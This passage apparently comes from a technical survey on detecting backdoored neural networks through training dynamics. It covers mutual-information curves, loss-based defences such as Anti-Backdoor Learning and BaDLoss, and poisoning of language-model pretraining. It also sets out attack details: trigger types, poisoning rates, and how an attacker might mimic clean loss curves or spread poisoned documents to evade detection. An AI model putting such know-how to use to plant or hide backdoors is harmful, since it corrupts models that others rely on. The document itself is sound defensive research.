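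Goldfeld and colleagues partly reconcile the two sides. True mutual information cannot fall in Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's deterministic networks, so the binned values must have been tracking something else, which Goldfeld and colleagues identify as clustering. In noisy versions of the networks, they observed compression with tanh but almost none with ReLU. A penalty that kept the tanh network's weight matrices close to orthonormal eliminated the compression, and test accuracy was 98% with the penalty and 97% without it. Compression is therefore unlikely to be necessary for good generalisation.

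Later results are mixed. *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports no compression in standard convolutional networks, even with tanh. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) finds no clear large-scale compression phase in a noisy convolutional network, and the number of fitting and compression phases seems to vary by layer. *Understanding and Leveraging the Learning Phases of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen observed compression consistently only in the output layer. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) notes that Schwartz-Ziv himself, working with Alemi, did not observe a compression phase in infinitely wide networks.

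The dispute matters for backdoors because Liu and colleagues define their stages by the rise and fall of $I(X;T)$. They observe a peak in ResNet-18, but they train with weight decay, which penalises large weights. If weight decay shrinks the last layer's activations while the noise stays at 0.4, the change in scale could cause some of the fall. A defender who trains differently might not find a peak to mark the transition.

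Saxe and colleagues also found that a network can discard irrelevant information while it is still fitting the labels, even as its total information about the input rises. Given an image of a frog with a trigger patch, a network could therefore start to discard information about the frog well before the stage called compression.

Neither problem prevents $I(X;T)$ from separating poisoned and clean images. A measure of clustering could help a defender even if compression does not always occur during learning.

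### The InfoNCE estimator

Goldfeld and colleagues' own estimator needed about four million samples for a network with at most a dozen neurons per layer, and the number required grows exponentially with the layer's size. The last hidden layer of ResNet-18 has 512 units. Liu and colleagues instead use InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced to train representations. It turns the measurement into a guessing game:

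1. Run an image through the network and record the noisy output $t$.
2. Mix that image with randomly chosen others to make a set of $K$.
3. Train a second network, the critic, to give a positive score $f(x,t)$ to each image $x$ in the set, with a high score for the one that produced $t$.
4. Average the logarithm of the true image's score divided by the mean score of the set.

The estimate is

$$\hat I = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{f(x_1,t)}{\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K} f(x_j,t)}\right],$$

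where $x_1$ is the true image. If $t$ reveals nothing, all scores are equal and the estimate is zero. If $t$ reveals only which of ten equally large clusters the image belongs to, the critic can rule out about 90% of the set. With $K = 512$ the estimate is then 2.29 nats, close to the true value of $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$.

The estimate cannot exceed $\ln K$, because the best the critic can do is always pick the right image. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, prove a tighter limit, which for a true value $I$ is equivalent to

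$$\hat I \le \ln K - \ln\left(1 + (K-1)e^{-I}\right).$$

This limit is below $I$ for every finite $K$ if $I$ is positive, and they argue that InfoNCE is not a valid estimator of mutual information. The error also grows with the true value. Liu and colleagues compare each true image with 512 others for $I(X;T)$, so $K$ is 513. True values of 6 and 7 nats would then have limits of 5.42 and 5.86, reducing a gap of 1 nat to 0.44. InfoNCE is therefore more useful for detecting a difference between two curves than for measuring its size, especially when both curves are high.

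Liu and colleagues tested the estimator on correlated Gaussian variables with known mutual information, where it was more stable and accurate than MINE, a neural alternative. They also checked three quantities in a CIFAR-10 network with 10% poisoning by Blend, Chen and colleagues' attack that overlays a faint pattern on the whole image. Let $B$ indicate whether an image has the trigger. One quantity was the information between $B$ and the label, which they estimated at 0.1929 nats against a true value of 0.1936. Another was the information between the image and $B$, which they estimated at 0.3208 nats against a maximum possible value of 0.3251.

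These checks are reassuring for small values of mutual information. The true value in the first test was about 2.9 nats by the Gaussian formula, well below the cap. None of the checks covers the range where the cap matters most, and *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) warns that mutual information for natural images is likely to exceed the cap.

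The mutual information between $B$ and the predicted probabilities was about 0.30 nats, compared with 0.19 between $B$ and the label. The probabilities therefore carry much more information than the label about whether an image has the trigger. This could not happen if the network gave similar probabilities to triggered images and real airplanes.

### Setting up the comparison

Liu and colleagues modified ResNet-18 for small images and added noise after the activations in each residual block. They report test accuracy above 90%, although one of their consistency checks uses an observed accuracy of 80%. They trained without data augmentation, starting from a learning rate of 0.01 and halving it after five epochs without improvement.

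At selected epochs, they estimated both quantities for four groups of images:

- the poisoned images in class 0
- the clean images in class 0
- a proportional mix of the two, matched in size to a clean class
- clean images from other classes

A defender who trains on the poisoned dataset could draw only the last two, using the labels alone.

The six attacks are BadNets, Blend, WaNet, FTrojan, Adap-Blend and a clean-label attack. Adap-Blend is a variant of Blend designed to make poisoned images harder to separate inside the network. The clean-label attack is Turner and colleagues' method with a patch in all four corners. Liu and colleagues chose the poisoning rates to make attack success comparable but do not give the success rates, so it is hard to tell how well each network learned its trigger.

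### Where the curves part

They describe the curves for four of the attacks. At 10% poisoning (25% of class 0 for the clean-label attack), the poisoned images in CIFAR-10 behaved as follows:

| Attack | $I(X;T)$ in early learning | $I(X;T)$ from compression to convergence | Final $I(T;Y_{\text{pred}})$ compared with clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Rises sharply | Falls, but stays above clean images | About the same |
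| Blend | Below clean images | Falls almost to zero | Lower |
| WaNet | Similar to clean images | Falls moderately and ends higher than for Blend | Lower |
| Clean-label | Class 0 as a whole is above other classes | Below clean images, though one passage suggests a rise | Slightly lower |

For BadNets, the curves separate early in learning. The network learns the patch quickly, as the rapid fall in loss on patched images also shows, and those images soon form their own cluster. After the transition, $I(X;T)$ falls, but it stays higher for class 0 than for the other classes until convergence, entirely because of the patched images in class 0. Liu and colleagues argue that the network encodes both the patch and the original object. In their two-dimensional plots of the last layer, the patched cluster later splits into smaller ones.

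This contradicts the simple prediction that the network would keep only the patch. The patched images come from all ten original classes, so if the last layer still separated them by original class, that alone could contribute up to $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ nats. Images from a single clean class lack this variety. The high value may therefore result more from mixing ten classes under one label than from the patch. Training a network with the same number of randomly mislabelled images and no trigger would help distinguish the two explanations.

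Blend also separates early, but in the opposite direction. The pattern covers the whole image and obscures the object, so the network soon discards the object's remaining features and keeps only the trigger. The poisoned images collapse into a compact cluster that stays apart from class 0. Near-zero $I(X;T)$ means that the noisy last layer barely distinguishes poisoned images from one another. Liu and colleagues interpret the low $I(T;Y_{\text{pred}})$ as reliance on a compressed, low-information trigger, but it would also be low if the network made nearly identical predictions for all poisoned images.

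WaNet's warped images separate from clean ones later, during compression, when the network begins to rely on the warp. The warp leaves the object largely intact, and the warped images stay mixed with clean ones during early learning. Once separated, they form a looser cluster than Blend's.

The clean-label evidence is harder to use because the explanations conflict. Liu and colleagues say that class 0 starts high because the adversarial distortions make its images more varied, and that the poisoned images end below clean ones because the network comes to rely on the patch and drops the original features. But when discussing the clusters, they say that poisoned images gradually merge into the target class, which increases $I(X;T)$ for both the class and the poisoned images. The early rise in class 0 as a whole is more useful to a defender, who can measure it without separating out the poisoned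 images.

No single checkpoint looks best for all four attacks. Early learning is most promising for detecting BadNets and the clean-label attack, while the compression stage is most promising for WaNet. Blend's poisoned images differ from clean ones throughout training, but the difference does not show in class 0 as a whole at convergence.

### Fewer poisoned images, other data and another network

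Liu and colleagues repeated the experiments at a lower poisoning rate of 1%, or 10% of class 0 for the clean-label attack. For all four attacks, the final $I(X;T)$ of class 0 was nearly indistinguishable from that of the other classes, but the poisoned images still differed. Under Blend and WaNet, their $I(X;T)$ fell rapidly to near zero, and under BadNets and the clean-label attack, their $I(T;Y_{\text{pred}})$ was markedly lower than at the higher rate.

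A short calculation shows why the signal fades for the whole class. If $s$ is the share of class 0 that is poisoned, then

$$I(X;T) = I(B;T) + (1-s)\,I_{\text{clean}} + s\,I_{\text{poisoned}}.$$

The last two terms average the information within each group. The first term is the information about which group an image belongs to, and it cannot exceed the entropy of $B$. This limit is 0.69 nats at 10% poisoning, where $s$ is 53%, and 0.31 nats at 1% poisoning, where $s$ is about 9%.

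The formula also suggests why Blend can be invisible at the class level. If the poisoned images contribute no information within their group and the layer separates the two groups perfectly, class 0 has $0.47\,I_{\text{clean}} + 0.69$ nats. This equals $I_{\text{clean}}$ when $I_{\text{clean}}$ is about 1.3 nats, because the information gained from having two groups then offsets the information lost within the poisoned group.

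For the 20-image clean-label attack in *Checkerboard*, $s$ is 0.4% and the first term is at most 0.026 nats. Even if poisoned and clean images differed by 5 nats, the class as a whole would shift by less than 0.05 nats. Liu and colleagues stop training the critic once improvements fall below 0.01, so a shift that small would be hard to measure reliably.

They also tested SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, using 4,000 images from each class. The curves resembled those for CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 experiment with the noise reduced to 0.2 also produced similar curves, but all values were higher, as expected when noise hides less information.

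In VGG16, an older convolutional network without ResNet's shortcut connections, $I(X;T)$ separated patched images from clean ones less clearly under BadNets than it did in ResNet-18. Liu and colleagues suggest that VGG16 separates the patch from the object less efficiently. Under Blend and WaNet, $I(T;Y_{\text{pred}})$ in VGG16 stayed higher than they expected, which they attribute to the network relying more on what remained of the original object. The clean-label curves were similar in both networks.

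These explanations remain untested, and the learning rate also differed (0.001 for VGG16). Saxe and colleagues warn that added noise prevents a fair comparison of mutual information across architectures, because two networks can compute the same function with different robustness to noise. A threshold set on ResNet-18 may not work on VGG16. The most obvious signal, the high $I(X;T)$ of patched images, weakened on VGG16.

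### The stealth score

Liu and colleagues summarise each attack in a single number. At a chosen epoch $e$, they take the absolute difference between a group $k$ from class 0 and the average of the other classes:

$$\Delta^{(e,k)}_{I(X;T)} = \left| I^{(e)}(0,k) - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1} I^{(e)}(i,\text{clean}) \right|.$$

Here $N$ is the number of classes, and $I^{(e)}(c,k)$ is the value of $I(X;T)$ at epoch $e$ for group $k$ of class $c$. They do the same for $I(T;Y_{\text{pred}})$, after rescaling all values to run from 0 to 1. The score averages over the chosen epochs $\mathcal{E}$ and the three groups $\mathcal{K}$ (clean, poisoned and all of class 0):

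$$\text{Score} = \frac{1}{2|\mathcal{E}||\mathcal{K}|}\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}}\sum_{k \in \mathcal{K}}\left(\Delta^{(e,k)}_{I(X;T)} + \Delta^{(e,k)}_{I(T;Y_{\text{pred}})}\right).$$

A lower score is supposed to mean a stealthier attack.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 10% | CIFAR-10, 1% | SVHN, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.282 | 0.480 | 0.532 |
| WaNet | 0.400 | 0.537 | 0.583 |
| Blend | 0.444 | 0.540 | 0.615 |
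| Adap-Blend | 0.474 | – | – |
| Clean-label | 0.528 (25% of class 0) | 0.465 (10% of class 0) | 0.493 (25% of class 0) |
| FTrojan | 0.550 | – | – |

On CIFAR-10 at 10% poisoning, the easily visible BadNets patch has the lowest score and the nearly invisible FTrojan the highest. Liu and colleagues conclude that stealth to a human viewer and stealth inside the model are different properties. But the clean-label attack has the lowest score both at the lower poisoning rate and on SVHN, so the ranking is not stable.

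BadNets' low score also comes from only one of the two quantities. Its average difference in $I(X;T)$ is 0.390, almost the same as Blend's 0.392 and higher than WaNet's 0.326. Its difference in $I(T;Y_{\text{pred}})$ is only 0.174, while the other five attacks range from 0.415 to 0.683. BadNets raises the poisoned images' $I(X;T)$ while Blend lowers it, but taking the absolute value hides this difference in direction, which a defender would need to know.

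The score is also a poor guide to how easily a defender could detect an attack. A higher score is supposed to mean a more conspicuous attack, and the scores of BadNets, WaNet and Blend all rose when the poisoning rate fell from 10% to 1%. Yet at 1%, class 0 as a whole had become nearly indistinguishable from the other classes by the end of training. The score includes the poisoned images as a separate group, so it can rise even when the difference a defender could measure shrinks.

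The score is also averaged over epochs, so it cannot show which stage of training separates best. A score for each epoch, based on the mixed group alone, would be closer to what a defender needs.

### What a defender could measure

Someone who trains the network on a suspicious dataset could add the noise layers, estimate $I(X;T)$ for each labelled class at every checkpoint, and look for a class with an unusual trajectory. At 10% BadNets poisoning, class 0 should stand out in ResNet-18. Liu and colleagues propose this kind of monitoring but do not test it as a detector.

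They include no clean networks for comparison, so they give no false-alarm rate or model-level AUC. They also do not report variation across random seeds.

$I(X;T)$ cannot easily pick out the poisoned images, because it is measured over a group of images rather than a single one. A defender could split each class into clusters using the last layer and compute the mutual information within each cluster. That might reveal Blend's compact cluster, but many activation-based detectors already look for such clusters without estimating mutual information.

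A customer who receives checkpoints but has only clean images would miss the effect seen under BadNets, where only the patched images raised $I(X;T)$ for class 0. The customer would also have to add noise to a network trained without it, so the values would depend on an arbitrary noise level.

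## Loss and gradients of individual examples through training

The loss has a separate value for every image, unlike mutual information, and computing it takes a single forward pass, whereas a per-example LLC estimate takes thousands of sampling steps. Recording the loss of every training image after every epoch therefore takes fairly little compute. Two defences, Anti-Backdoor Learning and BaDLoss, use these losses to find poisoned images during training.

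### Learning speed as a proxy for complexity

When an example's loss falls during training can indicate how complex the fit is, though a low loss alone does not. Wu and colleagues conclude from their training curves in BackdoorBench that networks learn the simple mapping from the trigger to the target class before the more complex mappings from objects to their classes. If an image's loss falls early, the network is therefore probably relying on something simple to classify it.

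The proxy is rough because speed also depends on how common and how strong a pattern is. As an illustration, suppose a linear model responds to a trigger of strength $\alpha$ through a single weight $w$, which starts at zero and has no effect on clean images. If a fraction $q$ of the images are poisoned and each has a loss of $\tfrac12(1-\alpha w)^2$, gradient descent with small steps gives

$$1 - \alpha w = e^{-q\alpha^2 t},$$

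where $t$ is the number of steps times the learning rate. The model takes ten times as long to learn the same trigger at a 1% poisoning rate as at 10%. A trigger of twice the strength takes a quarter of the time. The model uses one weight in every case, so these differences in speed do not reflect any difference in complexity.

Some clean images are also easy to learn. A network may fit a typical airplane against a blue sky within a few epochs, so a low loss early in training does not by itself mean that an image is poisoned.

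### Anti-Backdoor Learning

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) based a defence on the difference in speed. They first poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and trained a small convolutional network on each version. In all nine cases, the average loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones in the first few epochs. For six of the attacks, including BadNets, Blend and Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs.

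The three slower attacks were the striped SIG attack and two that target the network's internal features. They also had the lowest success rates of the nine, which fits Li and colleagues' claim that networks learn stronger attacks faster. But two of the three still succeeded more than 99% of the time, so an attacker may lose very little attack success by choosing a trigger that the network learns more slowly.

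Li and colleagues give two reasons why discarding the images with the lowest loss early in training, for example after five epochs, does not work as a defense. The loss curves are averages, so some poisoned images still have a high loss at that point, and some attacks need only 50 or 100 poisoned images to succeed. If the defender waits longer, many clean images also reach a low loss.

Their solution is to stop the clean images from catching up. For the first 20 of 100 epochs, they train on a modified loss,

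$$\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{sign}(\ell - \gamma)\,\ell\right], \qquad \gamma = 0.5,$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary loss on one image. Above 0.5, training lowers the loss as usual. Below 0.5, which means the network gives the image's label a probability above about 61%, the sign flips and training pushes the loss back up. This keeps the loss on clean images from converging, while the loss on poisoned images drops through the threshold. After epoch 20, the defender isolates the 1% of images with the lowest loss, or 500 images in CIFAR-10.

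In the BadNets experiment with 10% poisoning, all 500 isolated images were poisoned. Without the modified loss, only 26% were, compared with the 10% expected by chance. The modified loss also raised precision from 21% to 100% on a subset of ImageNet and from 89% to 100% on GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs. The results without it show that the early separation can be short-lived. The average curves were far apart within a few epochs, but by epoch 20 the poisoned CIFAR-10 images were hard to tell from the easiest clean ones.

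It is not entirely clear why the poisoned images escape, because the modified loss also pushes the loss on any poisoned image back up when it falls below 0.5. Li and colleagues attribute the escape to how fast the loss on these images drops.

Training then continues normally for 60 epochs, and the last 20 epochs raise the loss on the isolated images so that the network unlearns the trigger. For BadNets, this reduced attack success from 100% to 3.04%. Isolating the images after epoch 10, 30 or 40 instead gave success rates between 1.12% and 4.05%, so the exact epoch matters little once the modified loss limits how well the network fits the clean images.

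Perfect precision requires the defender to find only 500 of the 5,000 poisoned images. When Wu and colleagues applied the method to Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack, all 500 isolated images were poisoned at a 10% poisoning rate, but none were at 5%. If these rates are shares of the whole training set, 10% is 5,000 images, which is every image in the target class. Any 500 images from that class would then count as correct, so the success at 10% may partly reflect how easily the network learned the class.

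### Gradients and forgetting

BackdoorBench covers a wider range of poisoning rates and trigger strengths. Wu and colleagues recorded loss curves for the BadNets, Blend and SIG attacks while training PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In most cases, the loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones, and it fell even faster when more images were poisoned or the trigger was stronger, as in the one-weight illustration.

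To explain this, they tracked three more quantities for Blend at every epoch:

| Quantity | Definition | Poisoned images compared with clean ones |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | The size of the gradient | Much larger at every poisoning rate and trigger strength, especially early |
| Gradient signal-to-noise ratio | For one parameter, the squared mean of its gradient across images divided by the variance, then averaged over parameters | Much larger at every poisoning rate and trigger strength, especially early |
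| Forgetting ratio | How often the network predicts an image's given label in one epoch but not in the next | Falls with more poison and a stronger trigger, and is lower than for clean images only when both are high enough |

The signal-to-noise ratio measures how consistent a parameter's gradients are across images. If three images give a parameter gradients of 3, 4 and 5, the ratio is 24. If the gradients are −4, 0 and 4, the ratio is zero because the gradients cancel out.

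Wu and colleagues say the ratio is high because all poisoned images push the network towards the same class. They say the gradients are large because the images come from different classes and look very different from one another. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, each poisoned image still has a large gradient that points in a similar direction to the others, but there are too few poisoned images to dominate the updates. This would explain why the network learns rare triggers more slowly and forgets them more often.

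The signal-to-noise comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the trigger. The poisoned images share one label and the clean images have ten, so the clean images' gradients would agree less even if the trigger had no effect. Comparing poisoned images with clean images of the target class would be fairer. Unless the calculation corrects for it, random variation in the mean also makes the smaller group look more consistent than it is. This variation adds about 1/50 to the estimated ratio for 50 poisoned images (0.1% of CIFAR-10), but only about 1/50,000 for the nearly 50,000 clean images.

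The definition of the gradient norms is also ambiguous. An earlier version of BackdoorBench, by Wu and colleagues, describes the same analysis but calls them norms of the average gradient, while the later version calls them average gradient norms. For gradients of −4, 0 and 4, the norm of the average is zero, while the average norm is about 2.7. If Wu and colleagues averaged the gradients first, a large norm partly reflects agreement between images, so it adds little information beyond the signal-to-noise ratio.

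The earlier version also reports that both gradient measures were smaller for poisoned images when more images were poisoned or the trigger was stronger. This is probably because the network fits these images sooner, and an image's gradient shrinks once the network fits it. If the network learns an attack very quickly, the gradient signal may therefore be brief, so a defender would need checkpoints from the first few epochs.

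### The BadNets exception

BadNets, the attack with the simplest trigger, is the exception in BackdoorBench because the loss on its poisoned training images fell more slowly than the loss on clean ones. The finished network still responded to the patch on most triggered test images. Wu and colleagues suggest that image augmentation is responsible. Augmentation randomly alters each training image, for example by cropping it, which can remove a small patch near the edge.

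A rough calculation supports this explanation. If training pads each CIFAR-10 image with four pixels on every side and then crops a random window of the original size, a three-by-three-pixel patch in the corner stays whole in 31% of the windows and disappears completely from 40%. A frog image that loses its patch still has the label "airplane". With the earlier figure of 4.6 for the loss on such an image, these windows would keep the average poisoned loss at about 1.8 or higher, however well the network has learned the patch. Test images normally keep their patches, which would explain the high attack success.

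This also explains the conflict with Anti-Backdoor Learning, where the loss on BadNets images was close to zero after two epochs. Li and colleagues used no augmentation until after the isolation step. Liu and colleagues also trained without augmentation, and their network learned the patch early. An older study of BadNets by Shen and Sanghavi, which Li and colleagues mention, agrees with BackdoorBench's result: its networks were more accurate on clean images early in training.

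If a defender records the losses with augmentation on, even the most visible trigger could look hard to learn. The defender can avoid this by turning augmentation off while recording.

### BaDLoss

Wang, Ding and colleagues (2022) object in *Training with More Confidence* that poisoned examples do not always separate from clean ones early in training, because a backdoor that builds on the network's ordinary classification is more complex and can take longer to learn. A defender can address this by looking for examples that are learned either unusually fast or unusually slowly.

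Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting Against Simultaneous Data Poisoning Attacks*, do this with a method called BaDLoss (Backdoor Detection via Loss Dynamics). The defender needs the full training set and 250 examples known to be clean:

1. Add the 250 clean examples to the training set and train for 30% of the normal number of epochs.
2. After each epoch, record the loss on every example. Skip epochs in which the average training loss jumps to more than twice its recent average.
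3. Treat each example's losses as a vector $s_i$ and find the 50 clean examples with the closest vectors.
4. Score the example by its distance from these neighbours.
5. Remove the 40% of examples with the highest scores and train a new network on the rest.

The score is

$$\sum_{g \in \text{50 nearest}} \ln\left(\lVert s_i - g\rVert_2 + 10^{-8}\right),$$

although the pseudocode averages the distances without taking logarithms.

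Suppose the clean neighbours have losses of 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0 over three epochs. A poisoned image that the network learns quickly might have losses of 1.5, 0.2 and 0, and one that it learns slowly might have losses of 2.5, 2.4 and 2.2. Their distances from the neighbours are 1.71 and 1.58. BaDLoss therefore rates both images as about equally suspicious, while Anti-Backdoor Learning targets only images that are learned quickly.

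In real attacks, poisoned examples can have a higher or lower loss than clean ones during training. Alex and colleagues found that the network learned a blended noise pattern more slowly than clean data at low poisoning rates and faster at high ones. Under Narcissus, a clean-label attack that adds an optimised trigger to very few images, the poisoned CIFAR-10 images had a higher average loss than clean ones until epoch 10 and a lower loss afterwards. A defender who compared losses only around epoch 10 could miss the difference.

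The main experiments put several attacks into the same training set, as might happen if different people had tampered with data from the internet. The last two columns give the average attack success rate:

| Dataset | Attacks at once | Total poisoning rate | With BaDLoss | With other defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 7 | about 8% | 7.98% | 63.44% |
| GTSRB | 6 | about 10% | 10.29% | 74.83% |
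| Imagenette | 5 | about 9% | 19.17% | 41.74% |

BaDLoss reduced the average attack success rate from 88.57% to 15.61% on the full ImageNet dataset of 1.2 million images, 0.28% of which were poisoned.

BaDLoss gets these results by removing a very large number of clean images. On CIFAR-10, it removes about 20,000 images to catch around 4,000 poisoned ones, so at most a fifth of the removed images are poisoned. On ImageNet, below 1% are. With one attack at a time on CIFAR-10, average clean accuracy fell from 91.89% to 85.05%. The method can therefore disable a backdoor even when it ranks individual images imprecisely. A low attack success rate is thus only indirect evidence that the curves separate poisoned images from clean ones well.

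In the single-attack results, average attack success was 4.02% on CIFAR-10 but 32.70% on GTSRB, where the noise pattern still succeeded 67.26% of the time. Alex and colleagues suspect that the losses are noisier on small datasets, and warn that the method may wrongly flag examples from rare classes.

Anti-Backdoor Learning did much worse in these tests than in Li and colleagues' own. On CIFAR-10, attack success averaged 81.34% with the defence and 79.20% without it, whereas Li and colleagues reported 7.69% with the defence. These tests used different attacks and lower poisoning rates, averaging a little over 1% per attack. The lower rates cannot fully explain the gap, since Li and colleagues also reduced BadNets' success rate to 3.01% at a 1% poisoning rate. Alex and colleagues blame settings that Li and colleagues tuned for their own datasets, such as selecting the examples with the lowest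 losses at epoch 20.

An attacker who knows about BaDLoss could try to make the network learn poisoned images at the same speed as clean ones. A simple way to try this with the blended noise pattern is to adjust the poisoning rate. If the network learns the pattern too slowly at one rate and too fast at another, some rate in between might match the clean images. Alex and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They also describe an attack that optimises the trigger so that its loss curve imitates a clean one, but they expect it to take a lot of compute because it requires repeated training runs. They leave simpler versions for future work.

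### Poisoned documents in language-model pretraining

Image networks train on each example many times, but a language model may train on most documents only once during pretraining. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens (short pieces of text). The number of poisoned documents needed for a successful attack was nearly constant across these sizes. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning.

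In the one-weight illustration, progress also depends on the number of poisoned examples the model has processed and not on the poisoning rate, because the product $qt$ is proportional to that number. The illustration leaves out forgetting, which could matter when poisoned documents are thousands of steps apart.

If backdoor formation depends on the number of poisoned documents seen, a backdoor need not form early in pretraining. If an attacker spreads just enough poisoned documents evenly through the data, the backdoor would be complete near the end of the run. With twice as many, it would be complete about halfway through. The early separation in CIFAR-10 may therefore occur partly because the network processes thousands of poisoned images in the first epoch.

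In smaller experiments, Souly and colleagues varied the ratio of poisoned to clean data and distributed the poisoned samples non-randomly. Whether or not the order of the data affects attack success, it changes what a defender can observe. If every poisoned document falls in the last tenth of the data, checkpoints saved before then contain no trace of the backdoor.

Loss trajectories are also harder to collect in this setting. If a model sees a document only once, training produces a single loss for it, computed before the model has learned from it. A full trajectory requires computing the loss again at later checkpoints. Alex and colleagues estimate that a forward pass takes about a third as much computation as a training pass, so evaluating the whole dataset at ten checkpoints would take more than three times the computation of the training run. Checking a random 1% of the documents would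 be feasible but would miss about 99% of the poisoned ones.

### What the curves reveal about a whole model

Neither defence determines whether a model has a backdoor. On CIFAR-10, Anti-Backdoor Learning isolates 500 images and BaDLoss removes about 20,000, whether or not anyone has tampered with the data. When Li and colleagues ran Anti-Backdoor Learning on clean CIFAR-10 data, it did little harm, and the network's accuracy was 88.41%, compared with 89.12% after ordinary training.

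The curves can show whether the network learned poisoned or clean images first, even if it fits both equally well by the end of training. A defender could look for signs of this order without knowing which images are poisoned, for instance by tracking the average loss of each class. Suppose that after two epochs the patched images in the running example have a loss near zero and clean images in every class average 1.5. Only 4,500 of the 9,500 images in class 0 are clean, so its average loss is about 0.71, compared with 1.5 for every other class.

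This signal fades quickly as poison becomes rarer. The 20 poisoned images of the clean-label attack in *Checkerboard* would lower the average for class 0 only from 1.5 to 1.494. A difference that small would be impossible to notice because networks learn some clean classes faster than others.

Individual curves might still reveal those 20 images if their losses moved together in an unusual way. But as with Turner and colleagues' ranking of high-loss images, the most extreme curves mean little without a comparison to training on clean data. Alex and colleagues' 250 clean examples can't serve as that comparison because they show how clean images behave in a run that may itself be poisoned.

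## From trajectories to a decision about a model

None of the studies described so far trained enough clean and backdoored networks to show whether trajectories can be used to tell them apart. The closest precedent is TrojAI, a program run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) reports that the program's evaluation team produced 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored, to test other teams' detectors. Those detectors examined only finished models, but many of their problems would also affect a test based on trajectories.

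### The experiment step by step

An experiment on trajectories could go as follows:

1. Train one group of networks on clean data and another on poisoned data, using many random seeds. Give each backdoored network a clean partner with the same seed, architecture and training schedule.
2. Save checkpoints at fixed points and compute the measure at each one, using only data and labels that a defender would have.
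3. Align the runs, either by epoch or by equal loss.
4. Reduce each trajectory to a few numbers.
5. Fit a threshold on some of the networks.
6. Apply the threshold, unchanged, to networks with other triggers and architectures.

Matched pairs make a small average effect easier to see, but they can make a detector seem more accurate than it would be in practice, because a defender has one network and no clean partner with the same seed. Suppose a score varies across random seeds with a standard deviation of 10, and the backdoor always adds 2. Every backdoored network then scores higher than its partner, but the AUC is only about 0.56.

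The networks should also start from different random parameters. Reese and colleagues found that models fine-tuned from a single source model had similar weights, which made backdoors easier to detect. An experiment using such models would understate how much clean networks normally vary.

Aligning by epoch keeps any difference in how fast the networks learn, while aligning by loss removes it. If a gap appears only with epoch alignment, the measure may only reflect training progress, which the loss already shows. The loss used for alignment should be computed on trusted clean images. In the running example, a patch that the network has not yet learned adds 0.41 to the average training loss, so two networks with equal training loss may have learned ordinary images to different degrees.

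The summary numbers can include the level at one checkpoint, the slope between two, the time of the peak and the area under the curve. Suppose a measure at epochs 10, 20, 30 and 40 is 2, 4, 3 and 3 in a clean network and 2, 5, 4 and 3 in a backdoored one. Both curves peak at epoch 20 and end at 3, so neither the time of the peak nor the final level distinguishes the two networks. But the backdoored curve rises faster at first (0.3 per epoch instead of 0.2) and has a larger area under it (115 instead of 95).

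Many detectors fail at step 6. In TrojAI, one team's detectors did well on the image models they were built for and poorly on those from the rounds before and after. An early set of submissions from another team did very well on the models released for training and badly on the withheld ones.

A trajectory test could miss a backdoor because different triggers can move a measure in opposite directions, as BadNets and Blend did with mutual information. A defender who doesn't know the direction has to treat both unusually high and unusually low scores as suspicious. If the backdoor shifts a normally distributed score by two standard deviations and the defender accepts a 5% false-alarm rate, a threshold on the correct side catches 64% of backdoored networks, while thresholds on both sides catch 52%.

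### Controls for the other effects of poisoning

Poisoning changes more than the link between the trigger and the target class. In the running example, the poisoned training set also has 4,500 wrong labels, a class 0 that is nearly twice its usual size, and an extra visual feature. A measure could respond to any of these. The following training sets would help separate them:

| Training set | Wrong labels | Images labelled class 0 | Patched images | Does the patch predict class 0? |
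|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 | 0 | 5,000 | 0 | – |
| Backdoored | 4,500 | 9,500 | 5,000 | Yes |
| Random label noise | 4,500 | About 5,000 | 0 | – |
| Wrong labels in class 0 only | 4,500 | 9,500 | 0 | – |
| Class imbalance | 0 | 5,000, with 2,368 in each other class | 0 | – |
| Harmless patch | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000, spread evenly over the classes | No |

The class-imbalance set has the same ratio between class 0 and the others as the backdoored set, but only about half as many images, so the comparison needs a backdoored set of the same reduced size. The harmless patch has to appear equally often in every class, because putting it only on airplanes would be a clean-label attack. TrojAI used a similar control, putting triggers on images outside the class they were meant to affect and leaving the labels correct, so that the network could not learn to predict the target class from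 the trigger alone.

Random label noise is a demanding control because the network has to memorise each wrong label separately, so networks trained with it could easily look more complex than backdoored ones. A threshold that separates backdoored networks from ordinary clean ones would then also flag any network trained on carelessly labelled data. Such a flag may still be useful, but it is not evidence of a backdoor.

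Clean-label attacks need a different control because they don't change the labels or class sizes. For Turner and colleagues' attack, the natural comparison is a network trained on the same distorted airplane images without the patch.

Some clean networks also behave as if they had a backdoor, because they learned a shortcut from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass. These "natural trojans", as Reese and colleagues call them, caused false positives throughout the program. No relabelled or patched control set removes this problem, so the clean group has to be large and varied enough to include such networks.

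Accuracy and training time are also confounders. The TrojAI team found that detectors could mistake ordinary misclassification for a backdoor, so it kept only models that met accuracy requirements. In one object-detection round, detectors correctly classified 82% of models trained for fewer than 51 epochs and 76% of those trained for longer. If training stops at a target accuracy, backdoored networks may train for longer than clean ones, and a detector could then identify them from the length of the trajectory alone.

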